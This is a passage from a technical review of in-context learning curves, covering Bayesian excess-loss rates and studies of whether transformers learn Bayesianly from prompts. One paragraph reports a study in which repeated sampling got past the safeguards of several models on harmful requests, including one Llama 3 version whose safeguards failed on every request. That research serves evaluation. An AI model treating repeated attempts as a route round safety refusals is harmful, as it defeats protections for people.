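To find the rates, it helps to start with the learner's total excess loss over n examples. This is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the whole sequence under the true task divided by the probability that the learner gave it. The learner's probability is an average over tasks, weighted by the prior. Let π(D) be the share of the prior on tasks whose predictions cost at most D nats per example more than the true task's. Leaving all the other tasks out of the average can only lower it, so for any D,

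average total excess loss ≤ ln(1/π(D)) + nD

The first term is the excess loss from not knowing the task in advance, and the second is the excess loss from using an approximate task. The slope of the total is the excess loss on the next example.

**Finitely many tasks.** Setting D to zero leaves only the true task. With 1,000 equally likely tasks, the total excess loss is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the prompt is. The excess loss per example must therefore eventually fall faster than 1/n, and in fact it falls exponentially. If each example provides an average of D nats of evidence against a rival task, the rival's odds typically shrink as e^(−nD). The average over prompts falls more slowly, but still exponentially, because some prompts happen to fit the wrong task better. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves an exponential bound of this kind on the error in the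 predicted probabilities.

**Tasks with d unknown parameters.** A small error in a parameter raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. The tasks within D nats of the true one therefore lie within a distance proportional to √D in each of d directions, and π(D) is proportional to D^(d/2). The bound is then lowest at D = d/(2n), which gives

total excess loss ≈ (d/2) ln n + constant

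excess loss on the next example ≈ d/(2n)

Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, proved the formula for the total when examples are independent. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, also credit Rissanen, who in 1984 found the same growth in the length of the best code for a sequence. The full formula, restated in *Information-Theoretic Analyses of Two-Level Quantum Systems*, shows that the prior affects only the constant. A prior ten times less dense around the true parameters adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the total for the whole sequence.

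Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtained a comparable result for sources whose outputs depend on each other, as words in a text do, and whose behaviour changes over time. For example, a Markov chain with k states has k(k − 1) free probabilities, so its excess loss is about k(k − 1)/(2n). This matches the counting method that Liu and colleagues compared with LLaMA.

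Tasks of unbounded complexity have no fixed number of parameters, and more examples reveal ever finer detail. Bialek and colleagues worked out the case of an unknown smooth distribution over a range of values. One can picture the learner dividing the range into bins of width h and estimating the probability of each from n examples. Ignoring the detail within bins adds excess loss proportional to h, and estimating the probabilities adds excess loss proportional to 1/(nh), since narrower bins are more numerous. The width that minimizes the total shrinks as n^(−1/2), and the excess loss falls at the same rate.

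More generally, they considered priors for which π(D) shrinks roughly as e^(−B/D^μ), where B and μ are positive constants. The bound is then lowest when D is proportional to n^(−1/(1+μ)), and the excess loss falls with an exponent of 1/(1 + μ), which is always below 1. They expected the exponent to be larger for smoother distributions and smaller in higher dimensions, but did not have full calculations. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, by Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, also gives general results on such problems.

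| What the learner does not know | Total excess loss | Excess loss on the next example | Examples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of finitely many tasks | Bounded | Exponential | A fixed number more |
| d parameters | (d/2) ln n | d/(2n) | 2 times as many |
| A smooth distribution in one dimension | Proportional to √n | Proportional to n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |

The d/(2n) rate applies only when the number of examples, n, is much larger than the number of parameters, d. A task with a million parameters can therefore seem to have unbounded complexity at any practical prompt length. Bialek and colleagues saw hints that language does have unbounded complexity.

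### Learning the bias of a coin

A coin shows the difference between the exponential and 1/n rates. Suppose that the learner initially considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the posterior for a probability p is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), and its average is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule, the predicted probability of heads after seven heads in ten tosses is 8/12, or 0.67. The excess loss on the next toss is 0.003 nats if the true probability is 0.7, and 0.059 nats if the coin is fair.

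With one unknown parameter, the average excess loss should be about 1/(2n), or 0.05 nats after 10 tosses and 0.005 after 100. The table gives exact averages, and compares them with those of a learner who knows that the coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with equal probability:

| Tosses seen | Coin of unknown bias | Approximation 1/(2n) | Coin with 30% or 70% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
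| 1 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.005 | 0.000004 |

After ten tosses, the two learners' excess losses differ by less than a factor of two. After 100, the learner choosing between two known coins has an excess loss more than 1,000 times smaller than the other's. It would therefore be hard to tell an exponential from a power law in an experiment that stopped at ten examples.

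### Known topics and new ones

The same text can therefore give two different learning curves, depending on the prior. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) worked this out in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* for documents that draw every token independently from one of D topics. A topic is a list of probabilities for the K tokens in the vocabulary.

A learner that knows all the topics only has to identify the right one. This takes a number of tokens proportional to ln D, after which its excess loss falls exponentially. For a new topic, the best predictor uses Laplace's rule for K possible tokens. If token a has appeared C times among the t tokens so far, the probability that it comes next is (C + 1)/(t + K). The excess loss is about (K − 1)/(2t) once t is much larger than K. With K = 32, this is about 0.12 nats after 128 tokens.

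Which predictor should pretraining produce? The training documents contain only the D topics, so with unlimited data a sufficiently flexible model must end up with the predictor for known topics. But first it has to learn D(K − 1) probabilities. An ideal learner with N training documents of T tokens each has an extra loss of about

D(K − 1)/(2NT)

compared with one that knows the topics. This is the d/(2n) rule again, with the training tokens as the examples. With 512 topics and 32 possible tokens there are 15,872 probabilities to learn. The rule for new topics is much simpler and does not depend on the number of topics, so with many topics a model can learn it from far less text. One-layer transformers did learn it first. With more training documents they then specialised in the known topics, and their loss on new ones rose.

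More pretraining can change the shape of the in-context learning curve for the same prompt, so the in-context exponent depends on pretraining as well as the task. The theory also predicts a data exponent of 1 for this artificial language, while the exponents measured in training experiments on real text are about 0.07 to 0.37. Real text evidently does not behave like a source with a fixed, modest number of parameters learned at the ideal rate.

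### How exponential curves average to a power law

Published learning curves usually average over many tasks, and averaging can change their shape. Suppose that the excess loss on each task falls as e^(−rn), with a rate r that depends on how easy the task is to tell apart from others. If the density of rates near zero is proportional to r^(a−1), with a > 0, the average for large n is

∫ r^(a−1) e^(−rn) dr ∝ n^(−a)

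After n examples, the learner has largely identified the tasks with rates well above 1/n. Most of the remaining loss comes from tasks with lower rates, whose share is proportional to n^(−a).

If rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a = 1, and every task starts with an excess loss of 1 nat, the average excess loss is 0.1 nats after 10 examples and 0.01 after 100. A single task with the average rate of 0.5 would have 0.007 nats left after 10 examples and practically nothing after 100. The average falls with the same exponent as the excess loss on a coin of unknown bias, although none of the tasks has a parameter to estimate.

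*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to explain repeated sampling, in which a model attempts a problem k times and succeeds if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the average failure rate once failures are rare, falls as a power of k.

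Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density of p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. They checked this explanation on Pythia models solving 128 mathematics problems and on commercial and open models given 159 harmful requests, where success meant getting past the model's safeguards. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average followed a power law except for one version of Llama 3, whose safeguards failed on every request within the allowed number of attempts. That model had no tail of very difficult requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

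In repeated sampling, the model learns nothing between attempts, so the power law comes entirely from the mixture of problems. An in-context power law could come from identifying tasks exponentially fast, from estimating parameters, from tasks of unbounded complexity, or from copying, as in Zhang and Gilpin's experiments, so observing one does not show which of these is the cause. Measuring a separate curve for each task, averaged over many random sets of demonstrations, would rule out more of these explanations than measuring a precise exponent for all the tasks together.

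### Imperfect pretraining and remaining uncertainty

A trained model adds its own errors to the unavoidable uncertainty about the task. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separated the two for tasks in which a model predicts a number from several inputs. Nature first chooses one of T families of functions, such as linear functions, and then a function from that family. The prompt gives n inputs with noisy outputs, and the model has to predict the function's value for a new input. For squared error, they write

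total error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap, which here equals the model's excess risk, is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the Bayesian learner's. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after n examples even for the ideal learner. More pretraining can reduce the gap but not the variance, which falls only with more demonstrations.

This split holds for any model with bounded predictions. The Bayesian prediction is the average of the function values that remain possible, so their deviations from it average to zero. The title's claim that in-context learning is "provably Bayesian" is stronger than this identity, which would also hold for a model that ignored its demonstrations and had a large gap. A model is nearly Bayesian only if its gap is small.

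For that they proved an upper bound, using N pretraining prompts with p examples each. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, the average gap is at most

m^(−2s/q) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where m is the number of features the network computes from each example, q is the number of inputs plus one, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes with the examples. More features allow a better approximation but need more data. At the best m, the first two terms fall as (pN)^(−2s/(q+2s)). With five inputs and s = 1, the exponent is 1/4, so halving that part of the bound takes 16 times as much pretraining data.

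The proof assumes bounded inputs and functions, a training procedure that finds the best fit, and test prompts from the pretraining distribution. It also assumes a simplified transformer that gives every demonstration equal weight. Equal weights can be enough here because the order of the demonstrations carries no information. The theorem does not cover ordinary transformers, whose attention gives unequal weights that depend on the prompt.

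The bound on the posterior variance applies to any model, and it combines two of the rates derived above:

variance ≤ error within the true family + 5B² [ (1 − π)/π · e^(−Dn/2) + (T − 1) e^(−Cn) ]

The error within the family is the lowest that any method can guarantee for the family's hardest function. B is the largest absolute value a function can take, and π is the prior probability of the true family. D is the smallest average evidence per example against a wrong family, and C is a rate that depends on D and on how much the evidence fluctuates. The theorem assumes that D is positive and that the fluctuations have limited tails. The learner identifies the family exponentially fast but learns the particular function more slowly. Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that tests with few demonstrations mainly measure how well a model identifies the kind of task, while tests with more demonstrations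 also measure how well it learns the particular task.

The constants are too large for the result to predict performance with few examples. With B = 1, D = 1 and two equally likely families, the first exponential term alone is 1.1 after three examples, even though the variance of such functions cannot exceed 1.

In small experiments, the team trained a GPT-2-style model with ordinary attention on two families of functions with five inputs. The gap shrank with more pretraining prompts and with more examples per prompt. A fit that used both numbers explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while fits that used only one explained at most 3%. This supports the claim that the gap depends on both together, but the team does not treat it as a test of the exponents. After 12.8 million pretraining prompts, the gap was below 0.01, and about three or four examples were enough to identify the family.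 The families were easy to tell apart because the weights on the inputs averaged 3 in one and −3 in the other.

The team then tried three families. The table gives mean squared errors at the lowest noise level:

| Examples in the prompt | Transformer | Bayesian learner | Bayesian learner told the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

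With one example, most of the error comes from not knowing the family. After five, the Bayesian learner gives the wrong families a total probability of 0.001 on average, yet its error is still eight times that of the learner who was told the family, because its rare wrong guesses produce very large errors. The transformer's excess risk falls from 1.12 to 0.047, but grows from 6% to 43% of the Bayesian learner's error. A curve can therefore look nearly optimal on an ordinary scale but be far from optimal in relative terms. The relative gap matters more for counting how many extra examples the model needs.

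## Fitted formulas and direct tests: is in-context learning Bayesian?

Researchers have tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian by fitting formulas to learning curves and by checking whether models' predictions meet conditions that any Bayesian learner must satisfy. The checks are more informative, because formulas with no Bayesian basis also fit the curves well. Models often fail these checks, although on data as simple as coin tosses a failure may add only a few hundredths of a bit to the loss.

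### A learning curve from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the learning curve of a learner that knows a fixed set of tasks and has to work out which one its examples come from. With two tasks, the curve has four constants:

- ρ, the prior probability of the right task
- P₊, the probability of the right answer under the right task
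- P₋, the probability of the same answer under the other task
- K, the efficiency coefficient, which sets how much each example counts

Each example multiplies the weight of the right task by P₊ and the weight of the other task by P₋. A model reads an example token by token, though, and some examples are more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues multiply the number of examples n by K. At K = 0.5, two examples move the learner as far as one full update would. Averaging the two tasks' predictions by weight gives the probability of the right answer:

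p(n) = [ρ·P₊^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ)·P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ·P₊^(Kn) + (1 − ρ)·P₋^(Kn)]

The shape is easier to see after some rearranging. If w(n) is the posterior probability of the right task, then

p(n) = P₋ + (P₊ − P₋)·w(n)

w(n) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)·(P₋/P₊)^(Kn)]

This is a logistic function of n, an S-shaped curve. Each example raises the odds of the right task by the same factor, (P₊/P₋)^K.

Take P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.2, a prior of 0.01 and K = 0.5. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double with each example, because the square root of 0.8/0.2 is 2:

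| Examples | Posterior of the right task | Probability of the right answer | Distance from the plateau of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.053 |
| 15 | 0.997 | 0.798 | 0.0018 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.7999 | 0.00006 |

Near the plateau, every further example halves the remaining distance. The distance therefore shrinks exponentially, as expected for finitely many tasks, rather than as a power law. On logarithmic axes the curve steepens from a slope of about −8 between 10 and 15 examples to about −12 between 15 and 20. Changing the prior only shifts the curve sideways. If the prior were ten times smaller, the learner would need about 3.3 more examples to reach the same point.

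The derivation assumes that all the examples in a prompt are identical, so that each one raises the odds of the right task by the same factor. Real examples differ, and some fit the wrong task better. In the example above, the right task produces the right answer only 80% of the time, so a fifth of the examples drawn from it would halve the odds of the right task instead of doubling them. Averaged over such prompts, the probability of the right answer after ten examples is 0.47, compared with the formula's 0.75.

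Lowering K to about 0.3 brings the formula close to 0.47 at that point. Fitting K can therefore hide the error, but K then reflects both how varied the examples are and how efficiently the model learns from them.

### Comparing the formula with its rivals

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on GINC, the artificial data set that Xie's team had built for its theory of in-context learning. Their version generates text from five hidden Markov models, each chosen with equal probability, using a vocabulary of 50 tokens. They trained GPT-2-style models with 8 million to 114 million parameters on this text, then gave them prompts made of separate examples from one of the five hidden Markov models. Each example was 3 to 10 tokens long, and they recorded the probability that the trained model assigned to its last token. Only models with at least three layers learned from the examples.

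The rival formulas were a power law with a floor, a power law that is flat at the start, and a logistic curve in the *logarithm* of n. All three eventually approach their plateau as a power of n. The measure of error was the root mean squared error in the probability, divided by the average probability, so 0.05 means a typical miss of 5%. When the team fitted whole curves, every formula had an error of 0.027 or 0.028. Forecasting the rest of a curve from its beginning separated them more:

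| Share of the curve used for the fit | Bayesian formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian formula gave the best forecasts when fitted to only the first 5% of the points, and it did so again on a second set of models trained for equal numbers of steps. It no longer beat the power law once the fit included 10% of the curve.

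The lead also depended on how the team simplified the formula. With five tasks, the full version has 31 constants, because it includes a separate probability for examples from each task under every other task. Sharing some of these probabilities reduced the number to 16, about as many as the power law has. A different sharing scheme with the same number of constants had an error of 0.060, hardly better than the power law. The full version had the largest error, 0.182, because it had too many constants for so few points.

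One result does favour the Bayesian reading. The fitted priors were roughly equal across the five sources, as they should be, and K rose with the length of the examples. A power law's constants can't be checked in this way because they have no such independent meaning.

The team then fitted the formulas to curves from seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on six data sets. These were fits to whole curves, not forecasts. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for the logistic curve in log n. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the difference between the Bayesian formula and the logistic curve was. A single safety benchmark, which no formula fitted well, accounts for most of the average error. Without it, the error was 0.071 for the Bayesian formula and 0.070 for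 the power law.

The constants are harder to interpret for real models than for GINC. On a multiple-choice logic test, the fitted K for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.54 with instruction tuning and 0.033 without it. In the fit without instruction tuning, the probability of the right answer under the right task was 0.23, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, so there was little learning for K to describe. The fits generally suggest that post-training lowered the prior on suppressed behaviour more than it reduced the underlying knowledge.

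Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian in-context learning but do not prove it, because formulas without a Bayesian basis fit equally well.

### Evidence that grows more slowly than the prompt

Bayesian learners should approach their plateau exponentially, but many measured curves look like power laws. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by proposing that models give each further example less weight than the last.

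Their argument uses log odds, the logarithm of a task's odds, which turn Bayes' rule into addition:

log odds after n examples = log prior odds + evidence

When every example fits one task and contradicts the other, an ideal learner's evidence grows in proportion to n. This gives the logistic curve of Arora and colleagues. Bigelow's team instead assumes that the reducible loss on the nth example falls as A/n^a, as in earlier power-law fits, with a below 1. Adding this up over n examples gives about

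A·n^(1−a) / (1 − a)

They take the ratio of this total to n as a discount on the ideal learner's evidence, which leaves

log odds = b + γ·n^(1−a)

where b is the log prior odds and γ a constant. The probability of the right answer is then an S-shaped function of n^(1−a). With a prior of 0.01, γ = 1 and a = 0.5 (invented values), the first example adds 1 nat of evidence and the hundredth adds 0.05. The learner reaches even odds after 21 examples, whereas without the discount it would need about 5.

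The formula fits well. For Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 demonstrations, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98 over five sets of yes-or-no questions. It was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which needed far fewer examples to change its answers. The correlation was 0.96 on a task in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news had swapped meanings.

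The test behind these correlations was easier than it looks. The held-out data came from other settings of the model's internal activations rather than from longer prompts, so the test did not show whether the formula can predict results for longer prompts. The constants also describe averages over 100 random sets of examples, and Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula fits averages better than raw data.

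The reconciliation is also incomplete, because the derivation assumes the power law but the resulting formula does not reproduce it. Near the plateau, the remaining distance is about e^(−b − γ·n^(1−a)), which falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power of n. In the invented example, it drops from 0.0045 after 100 examples to 0.0000002 after 400. The distance would follow a true power law only if the evidence grew as the logarithm of n. When a is close to 1, n^(1−a) and ln n are hard to tell apart over a short range, so the two curves can look alike in an experiment.

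Discounting examples breaks Bayes' rule if the learner takes them to be independent. But a learner that suspects they all come from the same narrow source could reasonably treat the hundredth example as mostly repetition. Averaging over tasks that a model identifies at different speeds can also produce a power law, without any discounting. Since these explanations can't be distinguished by the shape of the curve, other researchers have tested the predictions more directly.

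### Learning from one's own guesses

A language model's prior is unknown, so *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) relies on a property that holds for every prior. When the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin, a learner is equivalent to a Bayesian learner with some prior if and only if it gives a sequence the same probability in any order. Statisticians call this property exchangeability.

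Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of this, the martingale property. A Bayesian learner cannot gain information from its own guesses, so if it fills in the observations before a later one itself, its average prediction for that later observation must equal its prediction for the next one.

The coin from the mathematical results shows how this works. After seven heads in ten tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3. Now let the learner invent the eleventh toss. With probability 2/3 it invents heads, and its next prediction rises to 9/13. With probability 1/3 it invents tails, and the prediction falls to 8/13. The average is

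2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3

which is where it started.

The team gave six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, data from known probability distributions, had them continue the sequences many times, and compared the continuations with those of a reference Bayesian learner. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures became more common when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown mean, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients with a symptom and a disease.

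Another test measured how fast uncertainty shrinks as a model sees more examples. For coin flips, the spread of a Bayesian learner's estimates should fall in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of flips observed. The spread shrank more slowly than this for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and roughly as expected for Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3. Slow shrinkage can mean that a model uses examples inefficiently, or that the continuations it generates misrepresent its actual uncertainty.

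Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The short continuations support this better than the long ones, because small errors build up. For example, a model with a hypothetical 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The team limited the length of the continuations for this reason.

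The test also depends on the learner treating order as irrelevant. Order nearly always matters in ordinary text, so a Bayesian learner trained on it might assign some probability to the source changing over time. Such a learner could fail the test while following Bayes' rule exactly. The results therefore rule out a Bayesian learner that treats order as irrelevant, which would suit these data, but not every Bayesian learner.

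### What order effects cost

A model can depend on the order of its examples and still predict well. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order effects rule out an exact Bayesian learner, and ask how much they add to the loss. They split a model's excess risk in two:

excess risk with one order = excess risk after averaging predictions over orders + cost of using one order

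The last term is zero for a model that ignores order and can never be negative. The team measured these quantities for Qwen2.5 models that had seen 256 random symbols. To prevent infinite losses, it mixed a 1% share of uniform guessing into each prediction. The table gives bits per symbol, and the last column uses the d/(2n) rule for the excess loss that even an ideal learner still has:

| Symbols | Parameters | Excess risk, one order | Excess risk, averaged over orders | Ideal learner's own excess loss |
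|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 7 billion | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Two | 14 billion | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Four | 7 billion | 0.039 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Four | 14 billion | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

(The two excess-risk columns measure the divergence in opposite directions, which should matter little for values this small.)

The excess risk is tiny in absolute terms, and most of it comes from order effects. But it is about three to seven times the amount by which the ideal learner's loss could still fall. By the same rule, the smaller model after 256 coin tosses predicts only about as well as an ideal learner after 30. The order effects are therefore small when measured in loss but large when measured in examples.

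The excess loss was also higher on other tasks. When the 7-billion-parameter model continued a series of number pairs related by a noisy straight line, its excess risk was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100. On factual questions with supporting passages, averaging over the order of the passages lowered the same model's loss by 0.10 nats per token, compared with 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a simpler learner, which predicts each symbol at its observed frequency. After four coin tosses, the 7-billion-parameter model was closer to the Bayesian learner than to this frequency rule by 0.13 bits, mainly because the rule gives no probability to a side of the coin that has not yet come up. By 256 tosses the two references were nearly identical, so the comparison could not show which one the model resembled. Laplace's rule matched the models about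 as well as the Bayesian reference at most lengths. That rule is Bayesian but needs only counting, so a model could match the Bayesian reference on coin tosses without representing possible tasks and weighing them.

The order effects appear to come from positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's position. Small transformers trained on coin tosses without positional encoding gave the same prediction for every order, up to rounding error, while those with any of four common encodings did not. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each example brought the model closer to satisfying a Bayesian rule by reducing the variation between orders about 21-fold, but the loss rose from 0.616 to 0.636.

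### Biased coins and fading memory

Coin tosses also show how a model weighs old evidence against new. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several open models, most with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, for the probability of heads. With no tosses in the prompt, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads about 60% to 80% when the prompt stated a different bias. Actual tosses had more effect than a stated bias. Three tosses improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

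In another experiment, the coin's chance of heads changed from 75% in the first 50 tosses to 25% in the next 50. A Bayesian learner that assumes the coin never changes would give all the tosses equal weight. The models adapted faster, so the team fitted a version in which each old toss's weight is multiplied by a factor g at every step. The best values of g ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Instruction tuning lowered g for Gemma and Llama but raised it for Mistral.

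Gupta and colleagues describe the updates as broadly Bayesian and attribute most of the error to poor priors, but they do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian. Their fitted values of g suggest a larger departure from Bayesian updating. At g = 0.91, a toss ten steps back has 39% of the weight of the latest one, and at 0.31 it has practically none. A learner with a constant g never estimates the coin's bias more precisely than an ideal learner would after about (1 + g)/(1 − g) tosses, which is 21 for the highest fitted value and 2 for the lowest, so its learning curve would level off early on a coin whose bias never changed. However, the values were fitted on a coin whose bias did change, and a Bayesian learner that expected changes would also discount old tosses.

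*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) removes that ambiguity by using coins with a fixed bias. The study showed 100 tosses to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and compared each prediction with Laplace's rule. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their predictions often moved too far towards 0% or 100% when the evidence supported only a moderate bias. One possible reason is that the prompt asked the models to predict the next toss. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, and a model trained to answer questions may put most of its probability on that guess.

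Smaller models could also give visibly different predictions for the same tosses depending on whether the tosses came in one prompt or one at a time in a conversation, so part of the departure from Bayes' rule comes from the form of the prompt.

The same study tested whether models use what they infer. Models were given a series of film ratings by an unknown user and had to identify which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve. In a Bayesian learner, the two should improve together. The Bayesian reference had more detailed information about the types than the models did, which explains some of the gap in accuracy between them, but not why larger models' better inferences did not reliably lead to better predictions.

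### Pretraining, prompts and explicit calculation

Transformers may still be capable of Bayesian prediction despite these failures. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which small transformers closely match exact posterior predictions. *Position* (2026), a paper about coordinating AI agents, attributes the conflicting results to mixed pretraining data and prompt design. On that view, how close the same model comes to Bayesian prediction could vary widely by task.

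Models can also calculate a posterior explicitly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether the probabilities models report are consistent and whether they change correctly as evidence arrives. To test consistency, they looked for sets of bets that, priced at the model's probabilities, would guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that can return at most 1. To test updating, they invented protein classes with made-up names and random properties, so the models could not rely on facts learned in pretraining. A model had to choose experiments and revise the probability of each class after every result.

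Without written reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, calculated the exact posterior when a formula for it existed and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no formula. In these cases the model applies Bayes' rule as a known procedure. This makes the final answer more reliable, but it does not explain the curves measured from next-token probabilities, which the model produces without first writing anything down.

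## Experiments with a known best learner: how many extra examples transformers need

To measure how well transformers use the examples in a prompt, researchers train small transformers from scratch on tasks drawn from a known distribution, then compare their in-context learning curves with that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. The transformers nearly match the optimal predictor on easy targets. On the hardest targets in the most detailed study, they needed nearly 50% more examples than the optimal predictor.

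### Training on random functions

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments. In its simplest task, each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the function multiplies each number by its own coefficient and adds the results. Every training prompt used new random coefficients and listed random inputs with their outputs. A transformer with 9.5 million parameters learned to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. It saw about 32 million functions in training, and the team then tested it on new ones.

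The outputs had no noise, so 20 pairs were enough to work out all 20 coefficients. The best predictor is least squares. When there are fewer than 20 pairs, it picks the smallest coefficients that fit them. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, least squares has an expected error of 1 − k/20 after k pairs. The transformer followed this curve closely. After 20 pairs, when least squares reaches zero, the transformer's error was 0.02, and after 40 pairs it was 0.0006.

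Both errors are tiny, but the transformer needs more examples than least squares only to reach the smaller one. The two methods each need 20 pairs to reach an error of 0.02. To reach 0.0006, least squares still needs 20 pairs, while the transformer needs about 40.

The transformer could not have achieved these results just by recalling functions from training. Even the best match among its 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new function. A transformer trained on only 10,000 functions did nearly as well, although the best match among those would have given an error of about 0.5.

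Garg and colleagues also tested transformers on functions for which they had no optimal predictor. On random decision trees, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.12, against 0.31 for the best version of XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. But the transformer had trained on millions of trees of exactly this kind and XGBoost had not, so the transformer's lower error does not show that it was near the optimum.

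The learned procedure also works best on prompts like those in training. When the team multiplied all the inputs by three, the transformer's error after 40 pairs rose to 0.58, but least squares would still have found the coefficients exactly.

### Memorising tasks or learning a general method

The optimal predictor depends on which functions are possible. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew the training functions from a fixed list. One predictor is optimal if only the functions on the list are possible, while another, ridge regression, is optimal if the coefficients can take any value but small ones are more likely.

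With up to 64 functions on the list, transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new functions. With longer lists they moved towards ridge regression. The standard model, with eight inputs, had a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, more training on the same list brought the model closer to memorising, and above it, closer to ridge regression. The paper's title calls the second outcome "non-Bayesian" because ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the wider distribution the list came from, not for the list itself.

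Why would training favour a predictor with a higher training loss? *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* attributes this to a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, but it has to store every one of them. The study expresses the trade-off as the log odds that a model memorises:

log odds = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and raised the compressed size to a fitted power. Early in training, the penalty is larger than the loss term and the model generalises. If ΔL is large enough, the loss term later exceeds the penalty and the model starts to memorise.

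For each kind of task, the researchers fitted only three constants: α, γ and the power in the complexity penalty. Mixing the two predictors in the formula's proportions explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. The formula did about as well on guessing the colours of balls drawn from urns. It also correctly predicted that the training time before memorisation takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted penalty for complexity was smaller for them.

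The power law in training data enters through N^(1−α). A learner that made full use of every sample would gather evidence in proportion to N. The study instead assumes that reducible loss falls as A/N^α. Summing this over training gives an effective number of samples proportional to N^(1−α), by the same step that Bigelow and colleagues use for demonstrations in a prompt. The two predictors are then equally likely at

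N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

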